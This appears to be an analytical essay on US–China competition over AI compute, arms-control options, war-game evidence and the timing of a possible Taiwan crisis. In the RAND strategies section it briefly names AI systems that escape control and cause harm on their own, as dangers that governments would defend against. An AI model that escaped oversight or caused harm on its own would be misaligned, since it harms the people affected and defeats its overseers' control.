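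Unlike uranium, which keeps its value, a stock of chips becomes less important every month. If America's compute tripled each year, a reserve equal to 10% of it would be worth about 3% after one year and 1% after two. The guarantee would have to grow with American compute, for example by giving China one new chip for every four that American companies installed. On the figures used for Taiwan, that would be about 5.4 million H100-equivalents in the coming year, or 2.7 times China's current compute. An American government that believed in an intelligence explosion would be very unlikely to agree to this.

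China may not want to depend on such a promise either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent has spoken of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. That fits Beijing's policy of buying Chinese chips even when they are worse.

### Limits on training or compute

Governments could slow a shift in power most directly by limiting the work that causes it. They could cap the number of chips each country installs, the size of training runs, or the amount of research AI systems do without people.

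Installed chips are the easiest of these to check. Large data centres show up in satellite pictures and on electricity bills, and inspectors could count chips by serial number. Training runs are harder to check, but inspectors could look for the constant data traffic between the thousands of chips in a large run, or limit the connections between groups of chips. Neither method would catch the small experiments that make up most AI research, so a limit on large training runs could barely affect a software-driven explosion.

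Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they think inspections have historically worked under those conditions. Their expectation would hold for a secret, isolated government project, but it doesn't fit the industry of 2026 well, because the leading companies use the same kinds of models and chips for research and for serving customers.

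Their argument also has a tension. They think superintelligence can bring a decisive advantage only if it arrives in a very rapid leap, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But a rapid leap would also give inspectors the least time to notice anything.

Older treaties show why it matters whether rivals have time to respond when a country leaves or cheats. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which take years to build and are nearly impossible to hide. A country that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice, as Japan did in 1934, and its rivals could start building in that time. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme, partly in institutes that did ordinary medical research. The treaty had no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly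 from a scientist who defected in 1989. Data centres are more like battleships because they are slow to build and hard to hide, but software improvements could be made in secret, as the germ weapons were.

A country's gain from cheating would depend on which chips it used. Suppose both countries agreed to do AI research on no more than 1 million H100-equivalents each, and China secretly added the 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have brought in. If λ is 0.6, its research would go about 36% faster. Foreign governments might not notice for months or even years, but over one year China would gain only about four months of progress.

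The chips that everyone knows about are the bigger problem. The United States has about 14.4 million, and within days or weeks it could move them all from serving customers to research, making that research about five times as fast. China has about 2 million and could speed up its research by only about 50%. Inspectors in the data centres would quickly notice the switch, but trade sanctions would take far too long to hurt, so Beijing would have to choose between sabotage and giving in.

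China would need limits on installed chips as well as on research, but the United States would be very unlikely to scrap most of its chips. A joint freeze on new chips would be easier, because neither country would have to give up any it already has, and the few companies that make processors, memory and lithography machines could help enforce it. A freeze would hold the American lead at about 7.2 to 1, whereas another year of building would raise it to 9.5 to 1. Beijing might think that unfair, but in the preventive-war model a state attacks because it expects to decline further, and a freeze would stop the part of that decline that comes from hardware.

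Neither government is close to proposing an AI arms-control treaty. At the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that such a treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Rules for developers may be a more realistic start. Gilad Abiri suggests in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next talks should cover what companies must do before they release a system. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, which would at least give them a common way to describe what a model can do.

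### Sharing one project

Some people would go further and have the leading countries build superintelligence together or not at all. A joint project would deal with the commitment problem most directly. Chinese and American researchers would work in the same building and see the same results, so neither country would have to trust the other about work it couldn't see.

A member of a joint project could still copy the model and leave. The theft might go unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original in place, but using the copy at scale would take hundreds of thousands of chips. The United States would gain more from leaving than China would, because it has far more chips to run the model on. To be safe for China, the project itself would have to control a large share of the world's compute, perhaps with chips that worked only if both governments gave permission.

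The transition to shared access would also be dangerous. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs only once controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side feared making its concession before the other did. A country leading in AI would similarly worry about sharing its best models before its rival had opened all its laboratories to inspection. A fast intelligence explosion might also be over before negotiators agreed on the order of the steps.

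Joint work on safety is a more modest form of cooperation, and each side would gain less by cheating. The two countries could, for instance, test each other's models for the ability to design a pathogen without sharing the models. Even this has limits, because a good test also shows a rival what the model can do.

### Two strategies that don't need a treaty

Two proposals from RAND try to reduce the danger without limiting AI. Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would restrain its use of new AI capabilities so that nobody thought it intended to subjugate them. He admits that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so the rest of his strategy is mostly work the United States can do alone.

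It would gather much better intelligence about foreign AI and about systems that escape control. It would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. It would also make data centres, power grids and other infrastructure harder to disable, while keeping the means to retaliate after any AI-assisted attack. Mazarr thinks this last part matters most, because he expects a growing number of separate dangers, such as engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and AI systems that cause harm on their own, and defences against those are useful whatever China does.

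Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which would prepare the United States to come through the transition safely whoever leads it, relies even less on Chinese cooperation. It requires no promise from China, so China can't undermine it by cheating, but it also offers China nothing.

Either strategy could prevent a Chinese attack only if China believed that it too would survive the transition. In the model, a guaranteed minimum removes the reason to attack, so the most valuable reassurance might concern nuclear weapons. Washington could promise not to use AI to hunt Chinese missile submarines and mobile launchers, but Beijing could not check what software American intelligence agencies were running and would probably prefer to build more of both. American leaders would dislike that build-up, but accepting it might reassure China more than a promise about AI would.

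Both strategies need time, and Mazarr assumes there will be enough because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. Dispersing data centres and securing power grids takes years, so a country that started only once an intelligence explosion was under way would benefit little.

### Could talks make a crisis more likely?

Negotiations can give a country in an AI race time to get ahead. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese China specialist, says the Chinese Communist Party's goal in 2026 was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" (HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). Diplomacy may also have slowed American controls on chips. HeadTopics cites reports that Trump had put off tougher limits, and he told reporters that you wouldn't want to insult China just before a visit.

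At present, such a delay would give China only a modest gain in compute. If China imports and smuggles 0.9 million H100-equivalents a year, as assumed earlier, it would gain 225,000 in three extra months, or about 11% of its installed compute. American companies would add millions in that time. While AI advances at its present pace, drawn-out talks therefore favour the United States in compute, unless China uses them to get the controls lifted.

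In an intelligence explosion, the side with the faster research, most likely the United States, would gain from every extra week of talks. Beijing would then be in something like Japan's position in 1941, when each month of negotiation used up more of Japan's oil. It might suspect that the talks were a trick, set a deadline and prepare to attack if it passed. A short joint pause in the fastest research while the negotiators met would reduce this danger. A government that refused to pause for even a few weeks, with inspectors present, would also reveal something about its intentions.

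The other risk concerns Taiwan. Xi told Trump at the Shenzhen meeting that relations could suffer unless the United States kept doing the right thing on Taiwan. If the leaders negotiate over AI, chips and Taiwan together, Beijing may offer restraint in AI in exchange for a weaker American commitment to the island. Even vague American answers could persuade Chinese leaders that Washington wouldn't fight, and encourage them to try an inspection regime or a blockade. If they were wrong, the result would be a crisis that neither country intended.

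Fear of such a deal could also lead Taiwan to limit what TSMC builds abroad, and American companies would then depend on the island for longer.

There is little evidence from 2026 that talks have made war more likely so far. Beijing might even have reacted less patiently to the November chip rule if the two leaders had not been due to meet again in December, at the G20 in Miami. Washington could lower the risk over Taiwan by keeping the AI talks separate from it and telling Beijing plainly that no agreement on chips or models would change US policy on the island.

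## What do war games and forecasts say about timing?

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival's self-improving AI. Researchers have used written scenarios and war games, in which people play the leaders, to explore when one might act. In one long-running AI game, the side that was behind often attacked just before its rival's breakthrough. American officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is unlikely before 2028, but the reasons they give are unrelated to AI. A war over Taiwan could therefore start before anyone automates AI research, or at the same time by chance.

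### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

War games can show things that mathematical models such as Root's can't, because players may do something the designer never thought of. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

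Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Tencent. The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to affect society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions, anything from a visa programme to an invasion, and decides how to spend its research capacity. All teams commit before they learn what the others have done. The facilitator works out the results, often with dice.

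Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, universities and student groups. In at least 39 games, some of them worked in AI or were training to.

Players often fought over compute. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and the Chinese team invaded to capture TSMC's factories. The invasions set American companies back significantly. In some games China also restarted the factories and gained compute, which would be much harder in reality. But Taiwan rarely decided the race, because losing chips slowed AI progress without stopping it.

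Military force seldom mattered much until the end of the game. Then, in quite a few games, the side that was behind used cyberattacks or armed force to try to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a few games, somebody used nuclear weapons. After the games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues were much more worried about a war caused by fear of AI.

These late attacks fit the preventive-war model, in which a state that can foresee its decline attacks in the last period before the decline begins. But the rules of the game may also explain them.

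### What the rules may have decided

The game probably exaggerates last-minute violence, because players near the end have little reason to hold back. They may lose if they do nothing, and they don't have to live with the consequences of an attack. Real leaders who survived one would have to govern afterward.

The game's two-year turns are also too long to date a crisis precisely. A nine-month intelligence explosion could fit inside a single turn, so the game can't show whether an invasion would come six months before the explosion or three months into it. That timing determines whether stopping Taiwan's chips would make much difference.

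The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to show players that rapid progress was possible and partly so that the political world would still look familiar by the end. They later found that real progress was closer to the game's pace than they had thought. Because every game assumes a race to transformative AI, the results can suggest how often an invasion follows such a race, but not how likely the race is.

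The choice of players matters most for how China behaves in the games. Facilitators found players mainly by word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. People who think advanced AI will decide the future are likely to play Xi as if he thought so too. Xi's plans and speeches suggest he has so far expected something more gradual.

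The evidence is also thin. Facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and the same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They don't say how many games count as recent. If China invaded in four out of 12, a standard 95% confidence interval for the invasion rate would run from about 10% to 65%, and that assumes the games were a random sample of possible futures.

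No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI for safety reasons, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This result is more persuasive because many players cared about AI safety. Race pressure evidently affected people who knew the arguments against racing, though here too the approaching end of the game may have made them bolder.

### RAND's American war rooms

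RAND has run a larger series, the Day After AGI exercises. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND now mentions hundreds of simulations on its website. Each run lasts two hours. According to RAND, all the players play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and asked for the government's help.

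The players had good reason to doubt the Chinese timetable. The budget was about twice what Goldman Sachs expected China's major companies to spend in 2026, but money can't produce the missing memory and processors within a year. The players debated whether the claims were true and wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. To remove bottlenecks at American companies, they often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, which amounts to building more compute at home.

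They had all received the same intelligence, but their other advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Others worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind China, and were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing. If real officials are similar, the timing of a crisis could depend on who is advising the president at the time.

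None of the published takeaways from Two Moonshots concerns Taiwan. Everyone was playing an American official and nobody could order a Chinese invasion, so this isn't evidence that an AI race would not affect Taiwan. The scenario also set the 12-month deadline, so the exercise can show how officials behave under such a deadline but not whether they will ever face one.

RAND's series has one clear advantage over Intelligence Rising because more of its players have done the job in real life. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report about a virus made with AI, lists 119 participants, including senior government officials, across ten exercises. Other scenarios in the series include Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises are better suited to preparedness.

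Military war games about Taiwan usually don't address timing either. The best known, which the Washington think tank CSIS published in 2023, simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times. The invasion always began in 2026, because the designers wanted to know who would win, not what would make China attack.

### Taiwan in written scenarios

In *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese spies steal an American company's model early in 2027. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Chinese leaders later consider invading or blockading the island because the United States has so much more compute. In both of the scenario's endings, they do neither, and the two countries reach a deal.

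By the time Chinese leaders consider a blockade, superintelligence is only months away, so halting chip deliveries would have little effect on the race. They might still threaten Taiwan to get an agreement, but a blockade meant to slow the race would have to begin at least a year earlier.

RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario also involves a crisis over Taiwan. It is one of the possible futures that Pavel, Ke and colleagues describe in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*.

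A scenario shows how one event could lead to another, but it covers only one of many possible paths. If a scenario requires six events, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about a 12% chance. Adding a seventh event might make it more convincing but would make it less likely. Because a Taiwan crisis could also come about in many other ways, estimating its chance would require considering all the paths together, including those in which nothing happens.

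Scenarios are more useful for deciding what to watch than for predicting when a crisis will happen. In *AI 2027*, military moves follow the theft of a model, so a real theft on that scale would be a reason to look more closely at Chinese and American forces near Taiwan.

### What American intelligence expects

The main public assessment is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, released on 18 March 2026. IAPP's *Thought for the week on the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment* quotes its judgement that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". US intelligence agencies also think Chinese leaders have no fixed timeline for unification, although Beijing says it must happen by 2049. They think Chinese officials know that an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging and could easily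 fail, especially if the United States intervened.

Many people had treated 2027 as the likely date of an invasion. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi had told his military to be ready to invade by that year. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) says the new assessment contradicts a common reading of his remark. The remark and the assessment can both be true, because a country can be ready to invade without planning to. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) notes that the Pentagon still said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027.

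The assessment covers only China's current plans for an invasion in 2027, and Xi could change those plans quickly. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, objects that the public analysis considers only an invasion. A blockade or an inspection regime could cut off chips without an invasion. The Washington Times (2026) reports that some China experts think the judgement about 2027 is wrong. It also reports that the agencies expect that China will "probably" continue preparing this year for taking Taiwan without a conflict.

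On 1 October, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) cited unnamed American officials who thought an invasion before 2028 was unlikely. They pointed to delays in China's military preparations, which anti-corruption campaigns have disrupted, and to Beijing's hopes for Taiwan's presidential election in January 2028. China might consider force afterwards if the Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing regards as separatist, won again, especially under the current president, Lai Ching-te.

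None of these public reasons involves AI, though the agencies may say more about it in secret. The March assessment says Beijing will weigh factors such as its military's readiness, Taiwan's politics and the chance of American intervention. It mentions semiconductors only as something a war might disrupt.

None of these statements gives a percentage, and "unlikely" could mean a 2% chance to one reader and 30% to another. A forecast that people can check later needs a date and an exact definition of the event, such as an invasion of the main island, the capture of a smaller one, or a blockade that lasts at least a week. Otherwise two forecasters who give the same number may be predicting different events.

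### Could a war over Taiwan come first?

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* raises the possibility in its title that a war over Taiwan will come before advanced AI. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, Xi is 73 and has tied his legacy to unification, and elections in Taipei or Washington could trigger a confrontation at almost any time. If AI takes decades to automate its own research, there will be many years in which a war could start for these older reasons.

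How likely this is depends on both forecasts. Suppose each event has a constant risk per year, w for a war over Taiwan and a for automated AI research, and neither affects the other. The chance that the war comes first is then:

w/(w + a)

A 50% chance of automated research by the end of 2035, nine years away, works out to about 7.7% a year. If the yearly risk of war is 3%, the probability that war comes first is 3/(3 + 7.7), or 28%. The table gives the result for other assumptions. Its dates range from roughly OpenAI's target to 2047, the estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 2047 date is probably too late for the automation of AI research alone.

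| Yearly risk of a war over Taiwan | Even chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% | 23% |
| 3% | 8% | 28% | 48% |
| 5% | 13% | 39% | 60% |

The war is more likely than not to come first only if AI progress is slow and the risk of war is high, but the chance is far from negligible in most of the table. If there is no invasion before 2028, as the American officials expect, and no blockade either, the chance with a 3% risk of war and fast AI progress falls from 8% to about 6%. With slow AI progress, it hardly changes.

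The formula treats the risks as constant, which is a simplification. The risk of war would rise after a Taiwanese election that went badly for Beijing, and fall if Chinese leaders became more confident that waiting favored them. A war that stopped Taiwan's chip production could also delay automated research by years, while fast AI progress might give Beijing an additional reason to attack. The formula leaves out the effect of AI progress on the risk of war because the argument is about a war that would happen anyway.

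If such a war came first, AI wouldn't have caused it, but the combatants would still have to decide what to do about compute. Washington might, for instance, divert chips from ordinary customers to military laboratories, and a crisis that began over an election could then become one about AI.

### What two separate forecasts can't show

Taiwan votes in January 2028, Amkor plans to start packaging chips in Arizona early that year, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March. If China blockaded Taiwan that summer, many people would say it had acted to stop American AI and others would blame the election, but no one could tell from the timing alone who was right.

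Forecasts made separately have the same problem. Suppose forecasters give a 12% chance of war over Taiwan and a 40% chance of automated AI research, both by the end of 2030. Both probabilities are consistent with each of these three scenarios.

| How the events are connected | Chance of war if AI research is automated by then | Chance of war if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| They are unrelated | 12% | 12% |
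| They tend to happen together | 24% | 4% |
| One tends to rule out the other | 3% | 18% |

In the first world, slowing AI would not change the risk of war, but in the second, a government that wanted to prevent war would have a strong reason to do it. The third could arise because wars destroy the chip supply that AI needs, or because a country with very capable AI is too dangerous to attack. The 12% and the 40% alone are not enough to determine which of these worlds we are in.

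Asking for the two conditional probabilities distinguishes these cases but doesn't establish a cause. War and automated research might happen together because hostility between Washington and Beijing encourages both. As relations got worse, each government would spend more on AI and be more willing to fight. Slowing AI would then do little to prevent war, even though forecasts of the two moved together.

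### Better questions

Useful questions would put the AI event first and keep the politics as similar as possible. Forecasters could answer these in pairs:

- If AI systems do at least half of a leading American developer's research with only high-level supervision by the end of 2027, will China invade or blockade Taiwan before 2030? What if their share stays below half?
- How do both answers change if Lai wins in January 2028, and if he loses?
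- If American companies can get 60% of their planned new chips without Taiwan by the end of 2028, will China invade or blockade the island in the following two years? What if they can get only 20%?
- If a Politburo statement describes American AI as a threat to China's survival, will China use force against Taiwan within a year? What if no such statement appears?

The first pair of questions is about AI progress, and the second is meant to check whether Taiwanese politics explains the difference. The third is a test of the idea that factories in Arizona make Taiwan a less attractive target. The last is about what leaders believe, which may not match what AI can do. A government already preparing to attack might publish such a statement to justify itself, so a large difference between the answers to the last pair would need careful interpretation.

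Even good conditional forecasts would be opinions about a war nobody has seen. Unlike forecasters, war game designers can change one fact and keep everything else the same. For example, RAND could give every group the same Taiwan crisis and tell a randomly chosen half that American AI had begun to improve itself. If the Chinese teams in those groups attacked more often or earlier than the others, the designers could attribute the difference to the news.

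For such an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attacks from 20% of games to 40%, RAND would need about 80 games of each kind, or 160 in total. That is feasible, since RAND has already run hundreds. RAND would also have to let someone play China, preferably people who have worked for the Chinese government or studied its leaders closely, because a group of Americans would mostly show what Americans expect China to do.
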